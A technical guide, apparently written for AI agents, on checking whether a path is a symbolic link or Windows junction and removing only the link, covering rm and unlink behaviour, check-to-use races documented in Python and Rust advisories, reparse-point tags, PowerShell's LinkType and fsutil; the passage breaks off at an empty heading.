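The loop removes one trailing slash per pass while the path ends in a slash and is longer than one character. Without the length condition, the root directory `/` would become an empty string, and a script that later added `/data` to that string would get a path at the root of the file system.

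| Input | Steps | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `data///` | `data//`, `data/`, `data` | `data` | The agent can check `data` with `test -L`. |
| `/` | None, because the length is 1 | `/` | Stop. This is the root directory. |
| `data/.` | None, because the last character is a dot | `data/.` | Stop. The final component is `.`, which names the target. |

The code could turn `data/.` into `data`, but someone who typed the dot may have meant the directory's contents, so it is safer to ask. Removing `..` would be wrong because `project/data/..` leads to `/mnt/archive`, the parent of the target, not to `project`.

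The traversal code behind GNU `rm` handles slashes differently because it has to preserve the path's meaning. The first version of the change, by Meyering (2012), in *[PATCH] fts*, reduces several trailing slashes to one, so `data///` becomes `data/` and still names the target. It does not turn `//` into `/`, since POSIX lets a system give a special meaning to a path that begins with exactly two slashes. On Linux and macOS `//` is the root directory, so the code above can shorten it safely.

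Windows paths can end in a backslash as well, which raises quoting problems of its own.

### Links in the middle of a path

A path can have no trailing slash and still lead through a link. Suppose the archive also contains a real directory called `old`, and a user asks the agent to delete `project/data/old`. `test -L project/data/old` is false and `test -d project/data/old` is true, because the final component is a real directory. But that directory is in the archive, so `rm -r project/data/old` deletes it there.

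The check covers only the last component of the path, and the system follows `data` before reaching it. A test in Brady's 2021 patch depends on this. It runs `rmdir -p sl/dir2`, where `sl` is a link, which should remove `dir2` and then its parent. The command removes `dir2` from the link's target and fails only when it tries to remove `sl`.

Resolving only the parent directory shows where the entry really is. The agent splits off the final component, resolves what is left, and puts the final component back unchanged. In `/home/ana`, this gives:

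```
$ p=project/data/old
$ echo "$(realpath "$(dirname "$p")")/$(basename "$p")"
/mnt/archive/data/old
$ p=project/data
$ echo "$(realpath "$(dirname "$p")")/$(basename "$p")"
/home/ana/project/data
```

The first result is outside the project, so the agent should stop and tell the user where the path leads. The second is inside the project and still ends in the link's own name. Running `realpath` on the whole path would hide this difference, because `project/data` would also resolve to a location in the archive.

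To decide whether an entry is inside the project, the agent has to resolve the project's path too, because a link higher up may change both. The comparison should include the slash after the directory's name, because `/home/ana/project-old/data` begins with `/home/ana/project` but is not in that directory.

A command can also act through a link that isn't in the path it is given. After `cd project/data`, the agent is working in the archive, and `rm 0001.csv` deletes the archive's file. Plain `pwd` normally prints `/home/ana/project/data` because the shell stores the path used to get there, while `pwd -P` prints `/mnt/archive/data`. `cd` and `rm` also treat `..` differently, so `cd ..` returns to `project`, but `rm -r ../tmp` deletes `/mnt/archive/tmp`. Resolving the parent catches these cases too, because `dirname 0001.csv` prints `.` and `realpath .` prints the archive's path.

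## Removing only the link on Linux and macOS

Once an agent has stripped the trailing slashes from `project/data` and confirmed that it is a symbolic link, it can remove the link with `rm project/data`. Plain `rm` is safer than `rm -r` because the check may be wrong or out of date. If `project/data` is a real directory, `rm` prints an error and deletes nothing, while `rm -r` deletes the directory and everything in it.

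### What unlink() does to a link, a file and a directory

Removal commands on Unix-like systems use two system calls. `unlink` removes an entry that isn't a directory, and `rmdir` removes an empty directory. Neither call deletes anything inside a directory, so `rm -r` has to make a separate call for every entry in the tree. Linux man-pages' *rm(1p)*, a copy of the POSIX text, defines `rm` as doing the equivalent of `rmdir` for a directory and of `unlink` for everything else.

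According to the Linux manual's *unlink(2)* and the macOS manual's *unlink(2)*, the call `unlink("project/data")` has these results:

| What `project/data` is | Linux | macOS |
|---|---|---|
| A symbolic link, dangling or not | Removes the link | Removes the link |
| A regular file | Removes the name, and the contents if it was the last name | The same |
| A directory, empty or not | Fails with `EISDIR` ("Is a directory") | Fails with `EPERM` ("Operation not permitted") |
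| Nothing (missing path) | Fails with `ENOENT` ("No such file or directory") | The same |
| An entry in a directory that the process cannot write to | Fails with `EACCES` ("Permission denied") | The same |
| An entry on a read-only file system | Fails with `EROFS` ("Read-only file system") | The same |

The behavior in the third row makes `unlink` safe to use after a check that might be wrong. If a colleague has replaced the link with a real copy of the dataset since the agent last looked, the call fails and the copy survives. The agent can tell from the error that its information was out of date.

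If `project/data` is a regular file, `unlink` removes it just as it would remove a link, so the agent still has to check first that the path is a link.

The Linux page also lists a dangling link as a cause of `ENOENT`, but this applies only when the link is in the middle of the path. If the dangling link is the final component, `unlink` removes it normally.

For a directory, macOS returns `EPERM`, the error POSIX prescribes, as *unlink(3p)* shows, while Linux has returned `EISDIR` since kernel version 2.1.132. Linux Standard Base, a specification for Linux distributions, describes the Linux behavior as a deliberate choice that the kernel's developers don't expect to change. The Linux error is easier to act on because `EPERM` ("Operation not permitted") on macOS can also mean that another user owns the link. An agent that gets this error from a script should therefore run `lstat` on the path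 again.

The agent should not retry with `sudo`. The macOS page limits the `EPERM` error for directories to processes that are not running as the superuser, so root may not have this protection. According to FreeBSD's *unlink(2)*, `unlink` traditionally let the superuser remove a directory's entry, which could damage the file system, but FreeBSD no longer allows this. In the mailing-list thread started by Polak, Brandon Allbery traced the superuser's ability to early Unix, where `unlink` did not descend into a directory and root had to unlink the `.` and `..` entries by hand before unlinking the directory itself.

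### Comparing the removal commands

The table shows what common commands do with `project/data`, written without a trailing slash.

| Command | If it is a link | If it is an empty directory | If it is a directory with files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unlink project/data` | Removes the link | Fails | Fails |
| `rm project/data` | Removes the link | Fails | Fails |
| `rm -f project/data` | Removes the link | Fails | Fails |
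| `rm -r project/data` | Removes the link | Removes the directory | Deletes the directory and everything in it |
| `rmdir project/data` | Fails | Removes the directory | Fails |
| `find project/data -type l -delete` | Removes the link | Removes nothing | Deletes every symbolic link in the tree and keeps the other files |

`unlink` is the strictest of these. GNU's *unlink* describes it as a minimal interface to the system call that takes a single file name and, on a GNU system, can never delete the name of a directory. On FreeBSD, `unlink` is another name for `rm`, but *rm(1)* allows it only one argument, which must not be a directory. This limit helps when a script is missing quotation marks around a variable. If `p` holds `my data`, `unlink $p` receives two names and fails, whereas `rm $p` tries to remove both `my` and `data`.

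Plain `rm` gives the same protection against directories. The Open Group specifies that, without `-r`, `-R` or `-d`, `rm` prints an error for a directory, leaves it alone and moves on to the next path. GNU's *rm* (2026), the September manual page for coreutils 9.12, documents the same default. Because `rm` moves on after an error, an agent should give it one path at a time. For example, `rm project/data project/cache.db` deletes `cache.db` even if `data` is a directory.

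`rm -f` isn't recursive, so it also fails on a directory, but it hides other mistakes. According to GNU's *rm*, `-f` ignores missing files and missing arguments and never prompts. If the agent misspells the path as `project/dat`, plain `rm` prints an error, but `rm -f` prints nothing and returns success, so the agent may report that it has removed the link. An agent rarely needs `-f` to avoid prompts, since by default `rm` asks about write-protected files only when its input comes from a terminal.

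An agent should not use `rmdir` to remove a link, because `rmdir` fails on every link but deletes an empty directory. The agent should also leave out the `-d` option of `rm`, which lets `rm` delete empty directories.

`find -type l -delete` looks safe because it selects only links. But if `project/data` is a real directory, `find` searches the whole tree and deletes every symbolic link it finds. In a JavaScript project, this could remove the links through which a package manager makes installed packages available. The option `-maxdepth 0` limits the command to the named path:

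```
find project/data -maxdepth 0 -type l -delete
```

The order of the conditions also matters. `find` evaluates them from left to right, so `find project/data -delete -type l` deletes each entry before testing its type. The `-delete` action also removes empty directories (Metzler and Voelker, 2022, *findutils/doc*). Since it works from the bottom of the tree upwards, each directory is empty by the time `find` reaches it, and the command has the same effect on a real directory as `rm -r`.

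The option `-H` also defeats the type test. The BSD manual page *find* says that, with `-H`, a link named on the command line is given the type of its target. A link to the archive then counts as a directory, so `find` leaves the link in place and searches the archive instead.

### Why rm -r is still the worse choice

`rm -r project/data` normally removes only the link, as the table shows. IEEE's rationale for the 2001 edition of POSIX explains that `rm` removes links rather than the files they refer to because it depends on `unlink`. An agent that always used `rm -r` would therefore get the right result whenever its check was correct and its path did not end in a slash.

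The agent doesn't need `-r`, because plain `rm` also removes the link. The option changes the result only if `project/data` is actually a directory, which the agent would then delete by mistake. It also makes a stray trailing slash more dangerous, because `rm -r project/data/` empties the archive, while `rm project/data/` fails.

The error from plain `rm` is useful only if the agent stops in response. Adding `-r` is a common response to "Is a directory", and it is correct when someone wants to delete a directory. Here the error contradicts the earlier check that the path is a link, so the agent should run the check again and tell the user what it finds.

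### Names beginning with a dash

A path that begins with a dash looks like an option. If the agent is working in `project` and wants to remove a link named `-f`, `rm -f` treats the name as an option and removes nothing. GNU gives two solutions:

```
rm -- -f
rm ./-f
```

The `--` marks the end of the options, so `rm` treats everything after it as a path. The prefix `./` works because the path no longer begins with a dash, and it works with `unlink` too. Only a dash at the start of the path causes the problem, so `project/-f` and `/home/ana/project/-f` are safe.

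A link named `-r` is more dangerous if the agent runs `rm *` in the directory that contains it. If the directory also contains `build` and `data`, the shell usually expands the command to `rm -r build data`, and `rm` deletes the real directory `build`. Writing `rm -- "$p"` for a single path avoids both problems.

### Permissions on the parent directory

The agent needs write and search permission on `project` to remove the link `project/data`. It doesn't need any permission on the target, so it can remove a link to a file that it isn't allowed to read.

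Some shared directories, such as `/tmp`, restrict removal with a setting called the sticky bit. Any user can create an entry there, but normally only the owner of the entry, the owner of the directory or the superuser can remove it. For a link, the owner of the entry is the link's owner, not the target's. An agent running as `ana` can therefore remove her link even if the target belongs to someone else, but it cannot remove another user's link to her file.

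An agent that lacks permission to remove a link may still be able to delete the files in its target. Suppose `project` is read-only for the agent's account but the archive is writable. `rm project/data` fails with "Permission denied". If the agent then runs `rm -rf project/data/`, it can delete all 1,200 files and still be unable to remove the link. After a permission error, the agent should ask the user before changing any permissions or trying another command.

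### Removing a directory that contains links

Sometimes the user wants to delete a whole directory, and recursion is correct. The directory may still contain links to data that the user wants to keep. Suppose `project` contains a file `notes.txt`, a real directory `build` and the link `data`, and the user asks the agent to delete `project`. A correct `rm -r project` proceeds like this:

1. It finds that `project` is a directory and lists the three entries.
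2. It unlinks `notes.txt`.
3. It finds that `build` is a directory, deletes the contents in the same way, and removes the empty directory with `rmdir`.
4. It finds that `data` is a symbolic link and unlinks it without opening the archive.
5. It removes `project`, which is now empty, with `rmdir`.

POSIX requires the fourth step. According to Ubuntu's copy of the text, `rm` must remove symbolic links themselves and must not follow them into other parts of the hierarchy.

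This protection does not extend to bind mounts, which look like real directories. GNU's manual warns about mounting `/home` inside a build directory this way. If the user forgets to unmount it, `rm -rf` on the build directory also deletes everything in `/home`. `--one-file-system` skips directories on other file systems, but it doesn't help if `/home` and the build directory are on the same one.

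Recursive deletion routines other than `rm` have not always handled links correctly. In Drush, a command-line tool for the website management system Drupal, the function `drush_delete_dir()` deleted files through symbolic links. In Drupal's *drush_delete_dir() function deletes symlinked files*, a user called this potentially dangerous and proposed that the function unlink links by default and delete their targets only when the caller asked. His patch made the function unlink them. One maintainer could think of no case in which anyone relied on the old behaviour, and another called it a bug and added the fix to versions 5 and 6. The new code had no option for following links. None of the participants reported losing files.

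Haskell's `removeDirectoryRecursive` had the same problem, but only when the path passed to it was itself a link. When Polak called it on a link to a directory containing one file, it deleted the file, then failed with the error "Not a directory" without removing the link. Another participant tested the function and read its code, and found that it did not follow links inside a directory. A test that only placed links inside a directory would therefore not have revealed the bug.

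Polak suggested trying to unlink the path first and treating it as a directory only if that failed. This order suits a recursive routine because it removes a link before the routine can enter it. When removing a single link, the agent should stop if `unlink` fails.

In Python, `os.unlink` removes a link and fails on a directory. `shutil.rmtree`, which deletes a directory tree, does not accept a link to a directory, according to Python's *shutil*. An agent that calls the wrong function on `project/data` therefore gets an exception, as long as the path doesn't end in a slash.

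### The race between check and removal

Another process, such as a build script, a file-synchronisation program or a second agent, can change the path between the agent's check and the removal. For example, a build script might recreate `data` as a real directory. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. The interval is longest when the agent checks and removes in separate tool calls.

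Suppose `test -L project/data` succeeds, and another process then replaces the link. The result depends on the new entry and on the command:

| What is at `project/data` by then | `rm project/data` | `rm -r project/data` |
|---|---|---|
| Another symbolic link | Removes the wrong link | Removes the wrong link |
| A regular file | Removes the file | Removes the file |
| A real directory | Fails | Deletes the directory and everything in it |
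| Nothing | Fails | Fails |

Swapping the entry can make `unlink` remove the wrong entry, but the call removes at most one because it has no code for descending into a directory. The same limit applies if someone replaces `project` with a link to another directory. `project/data` then leads to a different `data`, which `unlink` removes if it is a link or a file.

A recursive routine can delete far more, because it uses the path repeatedly as it runs. Sõmermaa (2008) demonstrated this with `shutil.rmtree` in Python 2.6. He copied `/etc` to `/root/etc`, added 50,000 small files to slow the deletion, and copied the result to `/tmp/attack`. As root, he started deleting `/tmp/attack` and suspended the program partway through. He then moved the directory away, put a link to `/root/etc` in its place, and resumed the program.

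`rmtree` kept removing names under `/tmp/attack`, which now led through the link, so it deleted files from `/root/etc`. It reported no error until after those deletions, when its final `rmdir` call on `/tmp/attack` failed with "Not a directory".

Rechecking the top directory during the removal would not have been enough. Sõmermaa described a routine deleting `/a/b`, which contains `c` and `d`. After it removes `/a/b/c`, someone replaces `b` with a link to a different directory that also contains a `d`. The final component of `/a/b/d` isn't a link, so checking it finds nothing wrong. He considered recording every inode number in advance and comparing them before each removal. Antoine Pitrou, a Python developer, replied that no system call could compare an inode and remove the entry atomically.

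The eventual solution was to work from open directories instead of paths. An early draft checked each entry without following links, then opened it by name, so the entry could be replaced between the two calls. In November 2011, Charles-François Natali added a pause there and used it to replace a directory named `etc` with a link to the real `/etc`. The routine read 162 entries from the real `/etc` and tried to delete `passwd`, which failed only because Natali wasn't running it as root.

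His fix was to call `lstat` on the directory before opening it and `fstat` after, then compare the device and inode numbers. If they differ, someone has swapped the directory, and the routine stops before deleting anything in it. An earlier draft compared only the mode, so a link to another directory with the same permissions would have passed.

Natali also pointed out that the routine keeps one directory open per level and could reach the system's limit in a very deep tree. He wanted it to fail in that case, because if it fell back on paths, an attacker could create a deep tree to force it to use the unsafe version.

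Hynek Schlawack added the new `rmtree` to Python on 23 June 2012. As Coghlan (2012), in *Add a shutil.rmtree that isn't suspectible to symlink attacks*, noticed the same day, it initially had no effect, because Python's interface to the system calls had changed for the beta release. Python 3.3 was the first version with the protection. It applies automatically on platforms with the necessary functions, and an agent can check for it with this command, which prints `True` if the protection is present:

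```
python3 -c 'import shutil; print(shutil.rmtree.avoids_symlink_attacks)'
```

Rust's standard library had the same kind of bug until 2022. The function `std::fs::remove_dir_all` checked whether an entry was a symbolic link and, if not, deleted it as a directory. An attacker could swap the directory for a link between the check and the deletion, and so trick a program with higher privileges into deleting files that the attacker couldn't delete. Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2022-21658)* (2022) reports that the team could do this reliably within a couple of seconds.

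The bug affected every version of Rust from 1.0.0 to 1.58.0. The Rust team published the advisory on 20 January 2022 and planned to release the fix in version 1.58.1 later that day. Florian Weimer had reported the problem in 2018, but the team hadn't realised how serious it was. The fix does not protect macOS versions before 10.10, which lack suitable system calls. A Rust program normally contains its own copy of the standard library, so an old program stays vulnerable until someone rebuilds it with a fixed version of Rust.

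The advisory also warns that checking the path before calling `remove_dir_all` does not help, because the new check has the same race condition. An agent therefore cannot make an unsafe recursive delete safe by running `test -L` first.

Three days later, vstinner (2022) compared the bug with Python's code and concluded that the code compares device and inode numbers to detect this attack. He still suggested a small improvement, since one early check used a path when it could have used the open directory.

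`find` has a similar weakness when it passes paths to another program. GNU's *Deleting Files* warns that someone who can change the directories during a search can make `find -exec rm` delete a file that only the user running the command could delete. `-delete` doesn't start another program. A change by Voelker in *findutils/doc* shows that it removes entries with `unlinkat`, which Python's protected routine also uses.

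### Removing a link relative to an open directory

`unlinkat` takes an open directory and a name, and removes the entry with that name from that directory. By default it behaves like `unlink`. With the flag `AT_REMOVEDIR` it behaves like `rmdir`. It has no recursive mode. An agent can use it from Python:

```
import os, stat

parent = os.open("project", os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY | os.O_NOFOLLOW)
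try:
    info = os.stat("data", dir_fd=parent, follow_symlinks=False)
    if not stat.S_ISLNK(info.st_mode):
        raise SystemExit("stop: data is not a symbolic link")
    print("removing link to", os.readlink("data", dir_fd=parent))
    os.unlink("data", dir_fd=parent)
finally:
    os.close(parent)
```

The script works like this:

1. `os.open` opens `project`. The flag `O_NOFOLLOW` makes the call fail if `project` is itself a link.
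2. `os.stat` looks up `data` in the open directory without following it, using the system call `fstatat`.
3. If `data` isn't a symbolic link, the script stops.
4. `os.readlink` prints the stored path, which gives the agent a record of where the link led.
5. `os.unlink` calls `unlinkat` with the same open directory and the same name.

The open directory stays the same even if another process renames `project` or puts a link in its place, so all three operations on `data` happen in the same directory. A series of shell commands using the path `project/data` cannot guarantee this.

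The name must be a single component. If the script passed `/home/ana/project/data` instead, the system would ignore the open directory, because an absolute path starts from the root. `O_NOFOLLOW` applies only to the last component of the path it opens, so for `/home/ana/project` it doesn't detect a link at `/home/ana`. The agent should therefore resolve the parent's path first and check that the result is the directory the user meant. On macOS, a C program can also give `unlinkat` the flag `AT_SYMLINK_NOFOLLOW_ANY`, which makes the call fail if there is a link in the middle of the path.

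Another process can still replace `data` inside the open directory in the short time between `os.stat` and `os.unlink`. `unlinkat` will then remove the new entry if it is a link or a file, and fail if it is a directory.

FreeBSD 13.0 added `funlinkat`, which closes this gap for a file the program already has open. It takes the open file as well as the name, and removes the entry only if the name still refers to that file. Otherwise it fails with the error `EDEADLK`. The Linux and macOS manual pages list no equivalent.

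On those systems, a script can narrow the risk by renaming the entry before checking it. The script creates a directory inside `project` that only its account can use, moves `data` there with `os.rename`, and unlinks the moved entry if it is a link. After the move, other users' processes can't swap the entry, but processes running under the same account still can. The script should use `os.rename` rather than the `mv` command, because `mv` copies and deletes files when the destination is on another file system. If the entry is a real directory, the script has to move it back, and until then, programs won't find `project/data`.

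## Detecting a link on Windows with LinkType and reparse-point queries

On Windows, an agent can check whether a path is a link by reading its `LinkType` property in PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell. The value is `SymbolicLink` for a symbolic link and `Junction` for a junction. PowerShell gets this value from the path's reparse point, the structure in which Windows stores both kinds of link.

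Suppose the project is now on a Windows computer. `C:\Users\ana\project\data` is a junction to `D:\archive\data`, which holds the same 1,200 files.

### Reparse points and their tags

A reparse point is a file or directory with an extra record. According to Microsoft's *About reparse points*, the record consists of data and a tag, a number that identifies the driver responsible for the data. When a program opens the file or directory, Windows uses the tag to decide how to handle the request. For a link, it opens the target instead. NTFS supports reparse points but the older FAT file system does not, so a memory stick formatted with FAT cannot contain a symbolic link or a junction.

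Windows stores four kinds of link-like entry this way:

| Kind | What carries the record | Tag | What the data contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| File symbolic link | A file | `0xA000000C` | The target's path, absolute or relative |
| Directory symbolic link | A directory | `0xA000000C` | The target's path, absolute or relative |
| Junction | A directory | `0xA0000003` | The absolute path of a directory, such as `\??\D:\archive\data` |
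| Volume mount point | A directory | `0xA0000003` | The name of a volume, such as `\??\Volume{...}\` |

File and directory symbolic links have the same reparse tag and differ only in the link's own directory attribute. Whoever creates the link chooses its type, which may not match the target. *Here's some odd behavior I encountered with mklink* describes a test in which a directory symbolic link pointed to the file `F:\1\bar.txt`, and trying to change into it gave the error "The directory name is invalid".

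Junctions and volume mount points also share a tag. A volume mount point, which Microsoft also calls a mounted folder, makes a whole volume appear inside a directory, often because the volume has no drive letter. The tag doesn't show whether `project\data` leads to one directory or a whole volume, so the agent also has to read the target.

Microsoft's *2.1.2.5 Mount Point Reparse Data Buffer* shows that a junction's reparse data holds two versions of the target. Windows follows the substitute name, while the print name is only for display. The program that creates the junction writes both, and they can differ, so the agent should rely on the substitute name if it is unsure where the junction leads.

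### Why the reparse-point attribute is not enough

Every reparse point has the file attribute `FILE_ATTRIBUTE_REPARSE_POINT` (`0x400`). The attribute is easy to read, and many programs have treated it as proof of a link. PowerShell could not yet show which directories were junctions when *Viewing Junctions with ‘dir’* (Sharples, 2010) modified its directory listing to put a `J` beside them. The code tested only this attribute, so it would also have marked any other kind of reparse point with a `J`.

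Go had the same bug. In 2017 a user called ttrunck found that Go's function for recognising directories failed on a OneDrive folder. Go described the folder as `Lrw-rw-rw-`, where `L` means symbolic link, and ttrunck traced this to a line that checked the attribute without also checking the tag.

OneDrive and similar services use reparse points for placeholders, which stand in for files stored online. A placeholder takes up about 1 KB, according to Microsoft's *Build a cloud file sync engine*, and Windows downloads the contents when a program opens it. Microsoft says people commonly but wrongly think reparse points are the same as symbolic links.

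Suppose `report.docx` is a placeholder in Ana's OneDrive folder. If an agent mistakes it for a link and deletes it, expecting the target to survive, it deletes her document. OneDrive will normally delete the online copy too, although she may be able to restore it from the recycle bin.

Microsoft's *Determining Whether a Directory Is a Mounted Folder* describes a two-step test. The program first checks for the reparse-point attribute. If it is present, the program reads the reparse tag and compares it with `0xA0000003` for a mounted folder or `0xA000000C` for a symbolic link. The program can get the tag from `FindFirstFile`, which returns it in the `dwReserved0` field.

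MITRE's *Claude Desktop* (2026), the record of the vulnerability CVE-2026-44470, describes a service in Anthropic's Windows application that ran under the highly privileged SYSTEM account and created files in a directory without checking whether it was a junction. Until version 1.3834.0 fixed this, a user without administrator rights could replace the directory with a junction and make the service create a file in a directory of the user's choice.

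### When Windows hides placeholders

Two programs can get different attributes for the same placeholder. In a test described in the Duplicati backup forum thread *Exclude offline files broken with OneDrive?*, PowerShell returned `0x501620` for a OneDrive file and a custom program returned `0x500020`. The second value lacks the offline (`0x1000`), reparse point (`0x400`) and sparse file (`0x200`) attributes.

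Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how common this is. According to the page on sync engines, Windows hides these reparse points from every program except sync engines and programs stored under `%systemroot%`, usually `C:\Windows`. But *RtlSetProcessPlaceholderCompatibilityMode*, Microsoft's reference page for the function that changes the setting, states that most applications get the full details by default.

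The tests support the first account, though the reparse points aren't completely hidden. In *Cant get reparse point information for the OneDrive folder*, a programmer's code read symbolic links and junctions correctly but failed on a OneDrive folder with the error "not a reparse point", while the system tool `fsutil` could read the same folder. Another participant found that `GetFileAttributes` left out the reparse-point attribute but `FindFirstFile` included it. Turning off OneDrive's "Files On-Demand" setting removed the reparse points.

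Windows PowerShell, the version included with Windows, is stored under `%systemroot%`. The newer cross-platform version usually isn't, but its developers chose to show placeholders anyway so the two would behave alike, as eryksun mentioned on Python's issue tracker in 2020. An agent that checks attributes in PowerShell is therefore more likely to encounter these false positives than one that uses a script in another language.

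### The name-surrogate bit

One bit in the tag separates links from placeholders. If the name-surrogate bit is 1, the file or directory represents another named entity in the system, as Microsoft's *Reparse point tags* defines it. Its value is `0x20000000`, and Windows provides a macro called `IsReparseTagNameSurrogate` to test it. In Wine, a program that runs Windows software on other systems, Henrie, in *include*, defined the macro as a bitwise AND:

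`tag & 0x20000000`

A nonzero result means that the tag belongs to a name surrogate. The calculation depends only on the first hexadecimal digit of the tag, which holds four one-bit fields:

- M is 1 if Microsoft owns the tag.
- R is reserved.
- N is the name-surrogate bit.
- D is 1 if a directory with this tag can have children of its own.

The first digit of `0x20000000` is 2, or `0010` in binary, so the AND keeps N and clears the rest. For the three tags that an agent is most likely to see, this gives:

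| Tag | Meaning | First digit as M R N D | AND with `0010` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0xA000000C` | Symbolic link | A = `1010` | `0010` | `0x20000000`: name surrogate |
| `0xA0000003` | Junction or volume mount point | A = `1010` | `0010` | `0x20000000`: name surrogate |
| `0x9000001A` | Cloud file | 9 = `1001` | `0000` | `0`: not a name surrogate |

Microsoft confirms all three values in its table of tags. It also lists fifteen more tags for cloud files, from `0x9000101A` to `0x9000F01A`, which give the same result because each begins with 9. In the same table, Microsoft forbids setting N and D together. A cloud folder needs the D bit because it has real entries inside it, so it can't be a name surrogate.

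As eryksun put it, a link has to be a name surrogate, but Microsoft also sets the name-surrogate bit on some tags that are not ordinary links. For example, the AND also gives a nonzero result for `0xA0000022`, a "tombstone" tag of the Projected File System, which lets a program present remote files as if they were local.

An agent should accept only `0xA000000C` and `0xA0000003` as links. For an unfamiliar tag, it can check the name-surrogate bit. If the bit is 0, the path is not a link. If it is 1, the agent should find out what the tag means before deleting anything.

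### Reading LinkType and Target with Get-Item

PowerShell does the comparison with the two tags itself. For the junction in the project, the output looks like this:

```
PS> $p = 'C:\Users\ana\project\data'
PS> Get-Item -Force -LiteralPath $p |
>>    Format-List LinkType, Target, Attributes

LinkType   : Junction
Target     : D:\archive\data
Attributes : Directory, ReparsePoint
```

`Get-Item` treats hidden items as missing unless it is run with `-Force`. Windows creates hidden junctions in every user's profile so that old programs can find directories that have moved. The sample output in *Quickly view all symbolic links, junction points and hard links* (2020) lists ten in one profile, including a junction from `My Documents` to `Documents`. An agent that mistook `My Documents` for a spare copy and emptied it would delete the user's documents.

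`-LiteralPath` stops PowerShell from treating square brackets in a name as a wildcard. The agent should first strip any trailing backslash, except in a root such as `C:\`, just as it should strip a trailing slash on Linux.

`LinkType` has these values:

| What the path names | `LinkType` |
|---|---|
| A symbolic link to a file or directory | `SymbolicLink` |
| A junction | `Junction` |
| A volume mount point | `Junction` |
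| A file with more than one hard link | `HardLink` |
| An ordinary file or directory | Empty |
| A reparse point with any other tag, such as a cloud placeholder | Empty |

A script that tests only whether `LinkType` has a value makes a mistake with hard links. The 2020 post filters a directory with `?{ $_.LinkType }`, which keeps every item whose `LinkType` isn't empty, including hard links. That works for the post's purpose of listing links before a server migration. But a regular file with a second name also passes the filter, so an agent should compare `LinkType` with the two values it wants:

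```
$i = Get-Item -Force -LiteralPath $p -ErrorAction Stop
if ($i.LinkType -in 'SymbolicLink','Junction') {
  "$($i.LinkType) to $($i.Target)"
} else {
  "stop: not a symbolic link or junction ($($i.Attributes))"
}
```

`-ErrorAction Stop` ends the script if the path is missing. Without it, PowerShell would print an error, leave `$i` empty and continue to the last branch, which would report the missing path as not a link.

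The `Mode` column in PowerShell's normal listing is less reliable than `LinkType` because it begins with `l` for links and for some other reparse points. For example, app execution aliases, small files that launch Microsoft Store applications, have an `l` in `Mode` but no `LinkType` or `Target`, according to Lightrun's *APPEXECLINK reparsepoints do not show target and link type*, a copy of a PowerShell bug report. Their tag is `0x8000001B`, so the name-surrogate bit is 0. The `l` can also mark a hard link. PowerShell 6.2 added a view for hard links, and in Microsoft's example of it, the Windows kernel file `ntoskrnl.exe` has the mode `la---`.

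### Differences between PowerShell versions

`LinkType` first appeared in PowerShell 5.0. In earlier versions the property doesn't exist, so PowerShell normally returns an empty value without an error, even for a junction. `$PSVersionTable.PSVersion` prints the version, and on anything older than 5.0 the agent needs `dir` or `fsutil` instead.

Windows PowerShell 5.1 can fill in `Target` for a file that isn't a link. *PowerShell wrong symbolic link resolution* (mmoossen) describes such a case. In reply, mklement0 called it a bug that no longer exists in version 6 and later, and recommended filtering on `LinkType` first. An agent should therefore use `Target` only to see where a link leads, not to decide whether a path is a link.

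PowerShell 7.2 made `Target` an alias for the .NET property `LinkTarget`, according to the release notes copied in ElevenForum's *General Cmdlet Updates and Fixes*. `LinkTarget` resolves only symbolic links and junctions, according to Microsoft's *FileSystemInfo.LinkTarget Property*, and is null for anything that isn't a link. For a hard link, `Target` lists the file's other names in version 5.1 but is empty in 7.2 and later. `LinkType` is `HardLink` in both versions.

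### Listing links with dir /AL

The older Windows command prompt, `cmd.exe`, has its own `dir` command, and the option `/AL` limits the listing to reparse points. An agent has to list the parent directory to see the link:

```
C:\>dir /AL C:\Users\ana\project
10/07/2026  09:14    <JUNCTION>     data [D:\archive\data]
```

If the agent runs `dir /AL C:\Users\ana\project\data` instead, the command follows the junction and lists any reparse points inside the archive. It will probably find none, and the agent could wrongly conclude that `data` is an ordinary directory.

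According to ElevenForum's *Find all symbolic links and junction points in Windows*, the label `<JUNCTION>` marks a junction, `<SYMLINKD>` marks a symbolic link to a directory, and `<SYMLINK>` marks a symbolic link to a file. A volume mount point is also labelled `<JUNCTION>`, with the volume's name in square brackets.

`/AL` selects by attribute, so the list can include cloud placeholders as well as links. To confirm that an entry is a link, the agent has to read its label, so it should leave out `/b`, which prints bare names without labels. Windows translates the labels in some languages. German versions print `<VERBINDUNG>` for a junction, so a script that searches the output for the English word would miss it.

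In PowerShell, `dir` is an alias for `Get-ChildItem`, which doesn't accept `/AL`, so an agent can run `cmd /c dir /AL` followed by the parent's path. Git Bash, the Unix-style shell included with Git for Windows, may convert an argument that begins with a slash into a file path, so the command there is `cmd //c "dir /AL"` with the parent's path inside the quotation marks.

### Reading the tag with fsutil

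`fsutil reparsepoint query` prints the tag itself, which makes it the best choice when `LinkType` is empty but the attribute is present. It takes the full path. For the junction, the main lines of the output are:

```
C:\>fsutil reparsepoint query C:\Users\ana\project\data
Reparse Tag Value : 0xa0000003
Tag value: Microsoft
Tag value: Name Surrogate
Tag value: Mount Point
Substitute Name:       \??\D:\archive\data
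Print Name:            D:\archive\data
```

Junctions and volume mount points share the "Mount Point" tag, but their substitute names differ. The substitute name of `data` is a path on drive D, so `data` is a junction. If the name began with `\??\Volume{`, `data` would lead to a whole volume.

For the symbolic link in the `mklink` test, `fsutil` printed the tag `0xa000000c`, followed by "Microsoft", "Name Surrogate" and "Symbolic Link". A cloud folder gives a different result. On Microsoft's support forum, a user called Malcolm posted the output for a folder that his backup software could not read:

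```
Reparse Tag Value : 0x9000201a
Tag value: Microsoft
Tag value: Directory
```

The output has no "Name Surrogate" line, and "Directory" refers to the D bit in the tag. The calculation for `0x9000001A` gave the same result because both tags begin with 9.

The `fsutil` query fails on an ordinary directory with Windows error 4390, "The file or directory is not a reparse point". The error comes from Windows, so other programs can show it too. In *System Error. Code*, acem77 got it from WinSCP, a file-transfer program. Some Windows versions also refuse to run `fsutil` without administrator rights, so the agent should read the error message before concluding that the path is an ordinary directory.

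`fsutil reparsepoint` also has a `delete` subcommand, which, according to Microsoft's *fsutil reparsepoint*, removes the reparse point but keeps the file or directory that carried it. On the junction, it would leave an empty directory called `data`. Malcolm had found advice online to use it on his cloud folder, but the command failed with the error "Access to the cloud file is denied". An agent that only needs to check a path has no reason to run `delete`.

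### The same junction in Python, Node, Git Bash and WSL

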